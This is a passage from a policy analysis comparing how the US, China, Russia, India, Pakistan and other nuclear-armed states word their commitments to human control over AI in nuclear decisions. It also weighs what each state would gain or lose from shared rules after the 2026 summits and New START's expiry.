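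Congress adopted its own version in Section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year. The section made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

This is stricter than a general promise of human control in one respect, because a "positive" action means that a person must act before a launch can go ahead. A system that fires unless an operator stops it would not meet that standard, although its supporters could argue that the operator controls it. But the clause covers how the military carries out the president's decision, not the information behind it. Congress also wrote that AI "should not" compromise the principle, which is softer than a ban.

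The Trump administration has repeated the American promise in different words. In its May 2026 report to the NPT review conference, it said it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. The new wording omits the phrase "all actions critical to", so it could be broader than the old wording and cover even actions that someone considers minor. It could also be narrower, because one person somewhere in the warning process might be enough to satisfy it. The change may not have been meant to alter the policy.

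### Russia, China, India and Pakistan

Russia has preferred to set its own rules on military AI. In comments on a United Nations resolution, it called human control over weapons that use AI "an important constraint" and said that the person who decides to use force is responsible for that decision. But it opposed putting "meaningful human control" and several similar phrases into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them.

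In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia wrote that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" in its handling of nuclear weapons, under the strict oversight of its top military and political leaders. It did not specify any steps at which a person must act. Even the Soviet Perimeter system, if it is still in service, might fit this description, since by some accounts officers in its bunker make the final choice.

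China repeated its support for human control in a white paper on arms control in November 2025, a year after the Lima meeting. It wrote that people must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control to prevent unauthorised actions. This statement is about weapons in general, and it may not cover warning systems, because they are not weapons.

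In February 2026, India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that decisions about nuclear weapons would remain under human control. Pakistan told the United Nations that it supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse the principle.

In 2024 Pakistan also accepted the broader Western formula by endorsing the *Blueprint for Action*, the outcome of a summit in South Korea on the responsible military use of AI. The *Blueprint* calls for human control over the actions that inform and execute nuclear decisions. The United States, Britain and France endorsed it too. The Arms Control Association records no endorsement by Russia, China or India.

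Its factsheet has no entry for Israel or North Korea, so it doesn't show whether either has said anything on the subject. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it would struggle to promise publicly to keep people in charge of them. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces gives the country's leader sole command over them and provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. This may mean a standing order to officers rather than a machine that launches the weapons, but it is hard to reconcile with a promise that a person will decide each time.

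### Two accounts of the September 2026 summit

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. At the White House he said that the United States and China had a responsibility to keep AI development under human control, according to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’*. On the same day Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too.

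Each government then published its own list of what the leaders had agreed. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains Beijing's list. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and Indian Defence News' *US–China Seal $30 Billion Tariff Truce, Launch Super-Intelligence Talks* (2026) describe the White House's list.

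| | White House | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the new talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel for reporting incidents | SI incidents | AI incidents |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both countries agreed to adopt it | Not in the list |
| Arms control with Russia | Trump argued for three-way talks | Not in the list |

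Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. ABC Color's *Canciller chino ve en la visita de Xi a Washington* (2026) reports that when reporters asked about the name, a Chinese spokesman said Beijing respected the American choice and wanted more discussion to reach a consensus.

The disagreement over wording could affect what the talks cover. Most people use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human. The White House seems to mean AI in general, although it says the term is for "applicable technologies", which leaves its scope open to dispute. Software that separates missile tracks from clutter is not superintelligent in the usual sense. If it failed, an American official could say that no superintelligence incident had occurred, while the Chinese wording would clearly cover the failure.

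Neither account explicitly includes nuclear weapons in the new dialogue, and the officials who prepared it came from economic ministries. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, to create a dialogue in which each side could tell the other about AI threats. The two governments could still bring in military officers later. Beijing's list separately includes a promise by the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

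Trump also told reporters that the dialogue would not slow American AI down, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He did not want the two countries to open up their technology to each other because he believed the United States was at least a year ahead.

### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, China. It is unclear whether their talks counted as the next exchange of the AI dialogue. The following day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on a rule for military AI.

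Bessent described the rule in different ways within one interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said people should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He later said nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. A rule covering any military decision would apply to a warship's gun that fires at incoming missiles on its own, but one covering only major operations probably would not.

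No text of the understanding seems to be public. The governments did not include it in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Beijing does not appear to have confirmed it either. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports the Chinese account, in which Xi said the two countries should coordinate to prevent safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. The Czech news site Volný notes in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting contains no specific limits on military systems.

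The Chinese account is compatible with Bessent's, but it is much weaker evidence of an agreement. It gives Xi's view of what the two countries should do about AI in general. The presidents may have agreed on a military rule in private and chosen not to publish it, or Bessent may have reported a general remark about human control as something more specific. No public evidence shows which happened.

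Trump's own remarks do not clarify much. According to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), he said at a press conference on 20 November that the United States and China could work together on AI safeguards, but also that "whoever wins SI wins". At the summit in Shenzhen, he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

The Lima statement of 2024 is still the firmer US-Chinese agreement, because both governments put it in writing. The understanding Bessent described would go further by also covering conventional operations. But by late November neither government had explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

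### The three-way declaration

Russian President Vladimir Putin also came to Shenzhen on 19 November, and the three leaders issued a declaration with four points, none of which mentions AI (full text in Global Times, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The first three points deal with reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

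The sentence about nuclear war comes from a statement that US President Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made in Geneva in November 1985. Two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Declarations of this kind are sometimes followed by serious agreements, but not always. Russia and China repeated the sentence in a joint statement in March 2023. According to TASS's *Russia, China convinced that nuclear war must never be unleashed*, the statement also called on all nuclear powers not to deploy nuclear weapons abroad. Four days after signing it, Putin announced that Russia would station nuclear weapons in Belarus.

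The promise of a dialogue is new, but the leaders set no date for it. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin conceded that the declaration's goals were not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but asked for "much more than rhetoric". ECFR calls the wording on nuclear weapons "modest and non-committal" and notes that Trump had wanted talks on "denuclearisation".

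China may also see dialogue as very different from negotiation. It has long argued that the United States and Russia should cut their much larger arsenals first. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported after the summit that three-way negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic for now.

The three governments could include AI in a dialogue on nuclear risks if they wanted to, but it is not an obvious first topic. ECFR suggests starting with advance notice of missile launches and permanent centres for crisis messages, and proposes nothing on AI. The published results from Shenzhen treat AI and nuclear weapons separately. Xi and Trump discussed AI, but the Chinese account of that part of their talks does not mention nuclear weapons, and the three-way declaration covers nuclear weapons but not AI.

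### What the wordings cover

| Statement | Key words | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | The political decision; other steps are unclear |
| US, UK and France, August 2022; US posture review, October 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Warning and advice, the decision, and the launch |
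| US and China, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| US Congress, 2025 fiscal year | "positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions | The launch |
| China, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons, nuclear or not |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Decisions, possibly including those on alert levels |
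| Pakistan, to the UN | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision |
| US, May 2026 | "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Warning and advice, the decision, and the launch |
| Russia, 2026 | "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" for human judgement | Not specified |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026, according to Bessent | no autonomy for AI in "major military actions" | The start of large operations, nuclear or not |

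Suppose software reports an incoming attack, perhaps falsely, and a president who receives the report approves a launch. Whether the launch is compatible with a promise of human control depends on the promise's wording, and sometimes also on what happened between the software's report and the president's approval.

| Wording | The software alerts the president directly | An officer forwards the alert without checking it | Officers check the sensor data first |
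|---|---|---|---|
| "The decision to use" | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |
| "Informing and executing" | Not compatible | Unclear | Compatible |
| "Major military actions" | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |

A person makes the decision in all three versions of the story, which satisfies the wording that Biden and Xi used. All three also satisfy Bessent's wording, because a human being is involved in starting the operation. Under either wording, a president could still start a nuclear war because of a program's mistake.

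The Western formula of 2022 does better because it covers whatever informs the decision, including the warning, so a person has to be involved in producing that warning. But even this formula does not settle the case of an officer who simply passes on what the screen shows. The officer is involved, but not in a way that would catch an error, and automation bias makes this case quite plausible. A stricter reading would require officers to see the original data and have enough time to reject the software's answer.

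Petrov's false alarm in 1983 shows why this difference matters. If the Soviet Union had replaced him with software that sent every alarm straight to the leadership, it would still have kept human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it would have removed the person who stopped the error.

Vaddi's "option 1A", in which autonomous weapons find their own targets after the president's approval, would satisfy the Lima statement if one approval counts as the decision, but it would be hard to reconcile with a promise of human control over carrying out that decision. It is unclear whether the option would satisfy Bessent's wording. Volný asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike, and the US government has not said.

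One advantage of Bessent's wording is that a rule on major military actions would apply if AI ordered a large conventional attack on air bases that also have nuclear roles. The target state might think its nuclear forces were under attack, but the promises about nuclear decisions would not apply because the attacker used no nuclear weapons.

### Consensus without a commitment

In a July 2026 factsheet, the Arms Control Association describes a "broad but loose consensus" on keeping a human in the loop. It also says that there are no agreed definitions or limits on AI in nuclear operations, and that the major nuclear-armed states are not discussing how to enforce the principle. Both judgements are right. Seven governments say that people should stay in control, and none has publicly argued for leaving a nuclear launch to a machine. The principle is easy to endorse, but it doesn't oblige any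 state to build a warning centre in a particular way.

People who say that no formal commitment exists are using a higher standard, which requires a text that several states have accepted, with duties clear enough for one state to show that another had broken them. The Lima statement has two parties but no duties beyond its one sentence. The Western paper of 2022 is more demanding, but Russia and China have not accepted it. The November understanding might have been a step forward, but without a text even its scope is uncertain. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war.

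The governments already disagree about how to word a shared text. Pakistan supports "meaningful human control", a phrase Russia does not want in any international agreement. The United States, Britain and France want a text to cover information as well as decisions, but the only sentence China has affirmed in writing with the United States covers decisions alone. At the 2026 NPT conference, negotiators could not keep even a reference to human control in the final draft.

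Loose promises can still do some good within the country that makes them. A US officer who objects to a new warning program can cite the administration's own words about informing the president, and Congress can ask how the program complies. Foreign governments can do much less with such promises. If China connected an AI system directly to its leaders' warning screens, the United States could call this reckless but could not show that China had broken the Lima statement.

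## What does each nuclear-armed state stand to gain or lose from shared rules?

A more precise rule would make a breach easier to prove but would also restrict the states that accepted it. How much a state would give up depends on who its rivals are, how quickly their missiles could arrive, and how sure it is that its own weapons would survive an attack. Some incentives are nearly the same for every state, and these favour at least a mild rule.

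### Reasons all nine share

Political leaders rarely give power away, and the authority to start a nuclear war is the greatest power any of them has. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will never make the decision to use nuclear weapons, because it will always be a decision about politics and war. This is convincing when leaders expect to be alive to decide, but less so when they expect to die in a first strike, the situation for which the Soviet Union seems to have built Perimeter.

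Each state also has reason to fear its rivals' mistakes, so it benefits from their restraint. It can ask for that restraint by promising its own, and it gives up little by doing so.

Governments give up little by making this promise because few want to do what it rules out. On ChinaTalk, a former White House official recalled suggesting in 2021 that the United States say it would not use AI to make nuclear decisions. Defense Department officials found the idea odd and asked why anyone would do that. The sentence got into the 2022 posture review almost because they had "bigger fish to fry". The cost of the commitment, *c*, was close to zero, but the reduction in risk, *d*, was probably small too, since nobody was planning to use AI this way. The promise may matter more if a future leader is tempted to let AI make these decisions.

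Even so, governments don't like making this promise in others' words. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for published national policies that keep AI-enabled nuclear command under human control. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from an Indian think tank, lists nine votes against, including six from nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The commentary concludes that the major nuclear-armed states wanted to avoid commitments that could later constrain their strategy. The United States, Britain and France had made much the same promise in 2022, so they probably didn't object to the principle.

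A rule that covered more of nuclear command would affect uses of AI that governments do want. The same commentary reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, a security policy group. She found that American, Chinese and Russian sources all identify uses for AI in early warning and in advising commanders. Chinese sources also mention missile guidance, and Russian ones mention planning for retaliation.

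### What ended with New START

Negotiators would have less to build on now than they had a year ago. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. According to NTI, it allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers in total, including those not deployed. (SIPRI's counts of deployed warheads are higher partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.)

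The treaty also let each side check on the other. Each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, and the two governments exchanged about 2,000 notifications a year through special centres in Washington and Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START treaty*. Much of this had stopped before the treaty expired. Inspections ended in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though it said it would respect the numerical limits. The expiry removed those limits and the legal basis for restarting inspections.

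DiNanno (2026), the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that the treaty allowed only one five-year extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the limits for another year, without verification. Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me", but apparently did not reply before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. On the day the treaty expired, he called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) says no negotiations were under way at the time.

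ECFR notes that, despite the expiry, the United States and Russia still carry out a range of measures against miscalculation that they agreed on during the Cold War. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* warns that both countries seem ready to deploy more weapons.

The loss of New START makes an agreement on AI harder, even though the treaty did not cover AI, because the American and Russian militaries have less practice in exchanging sensitive information and fewer officials who know how to do it. If a Russian warning program failed publicly, American officers would have fewer routine contacts to ask what had happened.

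### The United States

The United States already promises human control over the information behind a nuclear decision, the decision itself, and the launch. A shared rule on the same terms would change little for the United States and would bind rivals that have promised less.

The Trump administration also sees some value in talking to China about AI. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the new dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Ten days later he said keeping people involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

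That may be true of a general promise, but competition would matter a great deal to a stricter rule. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. Bessent called America's technological lead its best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, The Straits Times reports. The administration's 2025 AI plan also puts competitiveness ahead of regulation, according to Saalman. Officials who believe the United States is ahead may think it would give up more than China under an equal limit.

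The limit would also cover work that the armed forces consider useful. The former official on ChinaTalk called the idea of "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong". Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said in August 2026 that the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options" for managing escalation in a war with another great power. Planners preparing such options during a war would probably want fast software.

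Another difficulty is Golden Dome, the plan Trump announced in January 2025 to strengthen US air and missile defences, including with interceptors in space. The system would have to tell warheads from decoys and fire within minutes, so its designers will probably want a lot of automation. A rule about the decision to use nuclear weapons wouldn't cover it, because an interceptor isn't a nuclear weapon. But America's rivals worry that the shield would weaken their ability to retaliate after an American first strike. If it stopped 80% of the warheads that survived such a strike, a state with 20 left could get four through, while a state with 200 left could get 40 through. A shield that could not protect the United States from Russia might therefore still weaken China's deterrent, and Beijing and Moscow could reasonably ask for limits on it in return for any concessions.

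American politics would also make a binding agreement hard to get. A treaty needs support from two-thirds of the senators voting. The Senate approved New START in 2010 by 71 votes to 26, after President Barack Obama promised more money to modernise the nuclear arsenal. It still objected that the treaty left out shorter-range nuclear weapons, as Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, recalled in remarks published by the Hudson Institute. Senators could likewise object that an AI treaty left out Chinese cyber operations or missiles.

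Trump's position weakened in November, when the Republicans lost control of Congress in the midterm elections. Many Democrats support arms control, but their Senate leader, Charles Schumer, called the Shenzhen summit "a historic embarrassment", according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. A president can avoid the Senate by making a political promise, but the next president can drop it. The Federation of American Scientists also says that budget cuts at the State Department, the nuclear weapons agency and the office that oversees US intelligence have reduced the government's capacity to carry out a new agreement.

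### China

China could gain a lot from better protection against false alarms. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control lists strategic early warning and rapid response among the capabilities it is building. If China moves towards launch on warning, it will take on the risk of launching in response to a false alarm, a danger the United States and the Soviet Union learned about partly through accidents. China's warning systems are newer, and its officers have had less time to discover how they fail.

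Some Chinese researchers have argued that AI could help here. Saalman describes a 2018 report from Tsinghua University that suggested better reconnaissance could give leaders who don't trust each other more credible information. A scholar at Dalian Maritime University wrote in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable. Both sources also suggested that AI could help check compliance with arms control or disarmament agreements. Other Chinese experts worry that AI could weaken deterrence or lead to accidental nuclear use.

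A promise that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons suits China, because its leaders want nuclear authority to stay with the Central Military Commission. At Shenzhen, Xi also asked for open communication channels and mechanisms to manage crises, warning that mistrust could turn minor friction into a major conflict, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*.

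Since 2019, China has rejected Trump's proposal for three-way talks with the United States and Russia on limiting its arsenal. In February 2026 its ambassador in Geneva, Shen Jian, called the demand "unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible", according to Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). In October Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, repeated the argument that China's arsenal is far smaller and that the United States has a special responsibility to disarm first.

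American officials focus on the growth of China's arsenal. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in February that true arms control was impossible without China (Kimball, 2026, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*). According to SpaceWar, DiNanno accused China of using American and Russian restraint to expand "at a historic pace" and said it was on track to have over 1,000 warheads by 2030. China would have to add about 95 warheads a year to grow from SIPRI's estimate of 620 to 1,000 by the start of 2030. DiNanno also accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020. Shen said that China had never broken the test ban treaty.

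China's counter-offer sounds more ambitious. According to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026), Xi told Trump and Putin in Shenzhen that nuclear weapons should be completely banned and destroyed, as Chinese leaders have said since at least 1999, and Beijing proposes that the nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. ECFR notes that critics call such a promise unenforceable and possibly counterproductive. China would give up little, because it already makes this promise, but the United States would have to give up a threat it uses to protect its allies. Each government is therefore asking the other to start with the step that the other would find hardest.

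States negotiating over AI would not have warhead counts to argue about, but secrecy causes a similar problem. The Arms Control Association has published a proposal that military officials report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits. But a report on a system's weaknesses could help an enemy plan an attack. The United States could probably lose several command posts and still retaliate from its submarines. China has fewer weapons in reserve, so it would take a larger risk by publishing the same information. This is why Chinese officials tend to see transparency as favouring the stronger side.

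However, secrecy also carries risks for China. Yeaw complains that China says it wants to avoid an arms race but offers "essentially no transparency" to support this. American planners who can't tell how fast China's arsenal will grow, or how its command system works, have a reason to assume the worst and build more weapons. A limited exchange of information might leave China safer than silence, especially if it covered procedures, such as how officers check a warning, but not the location of equipment.

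### Russia

Russia has a large arsenal but worries about protecting it. Igor Korotchenko, a Russian military commentator, told the state outlet Sputnik that he was concerned about America's precision weapons and the possibility that it might put them in space. He said Russia wanted parity with the United States and was ready to negotiate a successor to New START with mutual inspections (*Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026). He does not speak for the government, but Russian officials have made similar points.

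Given these fears, Russia would gain most from limits on using AI to find submarines and mobile missiles, or to plan conventional strikes on nuclear bases. Those are also the limits the United States has most reason to refuse. A promise to keep launch decisions under human control would give Russia much less, because it wouldn't make Russian weapons harder to destroy. A detailed definition of human control might also lead other governments to ask how Perimeter works.

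Russian officials sent mixed signals about talks in the autumn of 2026. On 1 October Putin said that Russia was ready to return to negotiations with the United States on strategic weapons, and that Washington had not answered Moscow's proposals. On 20 October Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said there was no bilateral dialogue, TASS reported. A month later, the day after Putin signed the declaration promising a dialogue on nuclear risks, Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks with the United States, with or without China. He also said it would be rash to think of Russia's security only in terms of nuclear weapons when new kinds of weapons were appearing, according to TASS. These statements are compatible if Russia wants talks only on an agenda wide enough to include what it fears most.

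Russia also wants to include other countries' weapons. Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, said in October that the United States and Russia could not ignore the British and French arsenals. In a document setting out its terms for ending the war in Ukraine, Russia reportedly demands that Britain and France stop using their nuclear weapons to protect other European countries. The document also calls for NATO's forces to return to their 1997 positions, according to Fakti.bg's *Russia wants London and Paris to end Europe’s nuclear protection*, which relies on a New York Times report.

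Terms like these connect nuclear issues to the war in Ukraine. Trump said in October that he would attend a three-way meeting "not so much for Ukraine" but to discuss denuclearisation, according to National Herald's *Trump open to trilateral meet with Xi, Putin*. Putin still mentioned Ukraine in his opening remarks in Shenzhen. If Russia believes that Trump badly wants a nuclear agreement, it can ask for concessions on Ukraine in return. Russia could do the same with an agreement on AI, but it would have less leverage, because the United States doesn't seem to want a promise about AI from Russia nearly as much as it wants limits on warheads.

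### Britain and France

Britain and France could accept limits on AI in warning and launch more easily than the three largest powers could. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and France keeps its weapons on submarines and aircraft. Neither has missiles in silos that it might lose by waiting, so neither needs to launch on warning. Both already promise human control over every critical step.

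They also depend heavily on keeping their submarines hidden. Each has four missile submarines and normally keeps at least one at sea. An enemy that could reliably track the submarine at sea, and destroy those in port, could remove most of the country's nuclear force. A ban on using AI to track missile submarines would protect them, but it would also require them to stop using AI to track Russian ones.

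In other respects, Britain and France have become less willing to accept limits. President Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2026 that France would enlarge its arsenal and adopt "forward deterrence" to help protect other European states, and Britain has also announced an increase. A low ceiling on warheads would force them to give up these plans just as Europeans are becoming less sure of American protection. ECFR describes another fear, that Trump might make concessions on Ukraine to get an arms agreement with Russia. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, has said that starting with Russia's demands on European security would be walking into a "trap".

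Britain and France have preferred to discuss nuclear matters within the P5. That could help an agreement on AI, because the group includes China and Russia, and France currently chairs it. Ryabkov has said new consultations are possible as France sets its agenda. Talks on how officers should check a computer's warning would not require France to reveal how many warheads it plans to build. But Britain and France voted against the UN resolution on AI despite having made similar promises. This suggests they would want a text they had written, or at least one that only nuclear-armed states had negotiated.

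### India and Pakistan

A ballistic missile from India or Pakistan could reach many of the other country's cities in under ten minutes. If a warning took four minutes to reach a command centre, as the US Department of Defense estimates for China, leaders would have under six minutes to respond. Even if software made the warning instant, they would have less than ten.

SIPRI counts all of Pakistan's warheads and most of India's as stored, so neither country could easily launch its whole force on warning, which makes the short flight time less dangerous for now. As long as that remains true, both would give up little by agreeing not to let software speed up a launch. They could also gain from rules to prevent accidents like the one in 2022, when India fired a missile into Pakistan by mistake.

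The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan illustrates what may be the greater danger, that one side mistakes rapid conventional strikes for an attempt to disarm it. In April, gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and attacked targets in Pakistan on 7 May. Both sides then used missiles and drones, and India struck air bases deep inside Pakistan before a ceasefire on 10 May. If AI helped India choose and hit twice as many bases in a day in a future conflict, Pakistani commanders might think that India was trying to disarm them, even if a person had approved every strike.

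Pakistan would therefore gain from limits on AI in conventional attacks against bases with nuclear roles, while India would lose because it relies on conventional strikes to punish Pakistan without using nuclear weapons. Pakistan gives up much less by supporting the broad Western wording on human control. Because its conventional forces are weaker than India's, it would be more reluctant to accept a rule that made India confident no conflict could turn nuclear.

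India also has to consider China. The Observer Research Foundation notes that India has two nuclear-armed neighbours and that its troops clashed with Chinese troops in the Galwan Valley in 2020, with deaths. It sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the short or medium term, partly because India's political leaders insist on control and its military AI is still at an early stage. But it also argues that India must avoid "doctrinal rigidity" while others adopt AI quickly. Saalman found that Indian officials working on AI are reluctant even to discuss nuclear uses.

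A rule between India and Pakistan alone would be hard to keep because India would ask whether China had accepted it, and China compares itself with the United States. If the United States adopts faster software, China may follow, and India may then feel it has to respond, which would put pressure on Pakistan. If the United States and China accepted a limit, that could reduce the pressure on India and Pakistan.

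### Israel and North Korea

Israel and North Korea say little about AI in nuclear command, so their votes against the UN resolution are among the few public signs of their views. Neither belongs to the P5. Israel never joined the NPT and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so they also have no obvious way to take part through the treaty's review conferences.

Israel could support a general rule that people must approve major military operations, because doing so would reveal nothing about its undeclared arsenal. It could not easily report on its nuclear command system or let inspectors see it. An agreement on AI might therefore have to leave Israel out or be worded to cover any powerful weapon.

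North Korea has the smallest arsenal of the nine and strongly fears losing its leader in a surprise attack. Horns of a Dilemma (2026), the podcast of the Texas National Security Review, points out that machine-speed conflict is especially risky for states whose ability to retaliate is insecure. North Korea's restraint would therefore be among the most valuable and perhaps among the hardest to obtain. A ban on automatic retaliation might also require it to change its 2022 law on nuclear forces.

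North Korea might still want to join, because a seat beside the other nuclear-armed states would look like the acceptance of its arsenal that it has long wanted. The United States and its allies would resist an agreement for the same reason. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sees no sign that North Korea wants to slow its work on missiles and other means of delivering nuclear weapons.

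### Is AI easier to discuss than warheads?

In November 2026, Perry World House started a project based on the hopeful claim that AI in the nuclear field might offer more room for agreement than other nuclear or AI subjects. Perry World House's director, Michael Horowitz, worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, according to *Texas National Security Review*'s *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026). He also co-wrote the survey experiments on automated nuclear threats.

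Perry World House doubts that the Cold War model of arms control, which suited two superpowers, can work for three. Worry about AI has produced some international cooperation outside the old treaties, and nuclear diplomacy could make use of it. The institute accepts that states would still have to find shared interests, trust each other's commitments and overcome opposition at home. It also accepts that AI changes quickly, that private companies develop much of it, and that governments want to keep their options open while a technology is new.

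It argues that these last obstacles are real but often exaggerated. An agreement's relevance, it argues, depends on how fast armed forces can adopt AI, and they are slow enough that an agreement made now would stay relevant for years. It also describes the role of private companies as an advantage, because some of their standards and testing methods are already public and governments could refer to them in an agreement without revealing secret programmes.

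Recent diplomacy gives some support to the idea that China is more open to rules on AI in nuclear weapons than to limits on warheads. When Xi and Biden endorsed human control over nuclear use in 2024, China had already suspended its arms control talks with the United States. In the autumn of 2026, China set up an AI dialogue with the United States and rejected three-way arms talks, all within about three weeks. China's main objection to warhead limits is that its arsenal is much smaller, and that objection doesn't apply to a rule requiring human control over nuclear use.

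However, the Lima statement required almost no concessions, and the new dialogue does not limit any weapon. It is fairer to compare them with the statement that nobody can win a nuclear war, which all of the P5 have also accepted, and by that comparison agreement on AI doesn't look much easier to reach. Comparing them with a treaty on warheads is misleading because such a treaty would require a state to give up weapons it has or wants.

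There is also evidence against the claim. Negotiators at the 2026 NPT conference removed a reference to human control from their draft, and six nuclear-armed states voted against the UN resolution. When a proposal covers early warning, submarine tracking or strike planning, governments have secrets and advantages to protect, much as they do with warheads. They also have almost no experience in agreeing what military software may do, despite decades of practice in counting missiles.

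Perry World House's answer on speed is only partly convincing. It fits warning satellites and launch systems, which armed forces certify over many years, better than it fits language models, which staff can start using for office work without any change to the nuclear command system. Public tests of commercial models are also useful, but a military version trained on secret data might behave differently.

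The claim seems right about statements of principle and talks between specialists, where discussing AI avoids the argument over the size of arsenals. Nobody has yet shown that it holds for limits on uses of AI that governments value. Talks could also break down for unrelated reasons, as the US-Chinese nuclear talks did over Taiwan.

The terms in the table below are inferences from each state's forces, votes and public statements. No government has formally offered them, and the entries for Israel and North Korea are the least certain.

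| State | Could probably accept | Would probably refuse | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Human control over warning, decision and launch; exchange of testing methods | Limits on missile defence, submarine tracking or AI development | It already makes the promise, but wants to keep its lead, and a treaty needs 67 votes if every senator takes part |
| China | Human control over the decision; crisis channels; perhaps talks on checking warnings | Warhead limits; audits of its command system | Its smaller arsenal depends more on secrecy |
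| Russia | A general statement on human judgement; limits on precision and space weapons that bind the United States | A detailed definition of human control; arms limits that ignore Britain and France | It fears for its ability to retaliate and connects nuclear talks to Ukraine |
| Britain and France | Human control over every critical step; slower, better-checked warning | Low warhead ceilings; an end to nuclear protection for allies | Their submarines reduce the pressure to fire early, but Europe relies on them more |
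| India | A national promise that people will decide | Limits that bind India and Pakistan but not China | It has two nuclear-armed rivals |
| Pakistan | The broad Western wording; limits on AI in strikes against nuclear bases | A rule that made a conventional attack by India safer | Its conventional forces are weaker than India's |
| Israel | A general rule on human approval of major operations | Reports or inspections that would confirm its arsenal | It does not admit to having nuclear weapons |
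| North Korea | Perhaps a statement that its leader alone decides | A ban on automatic retaliation; inspections | It fears losing its leader and its few weapons in a first strike |

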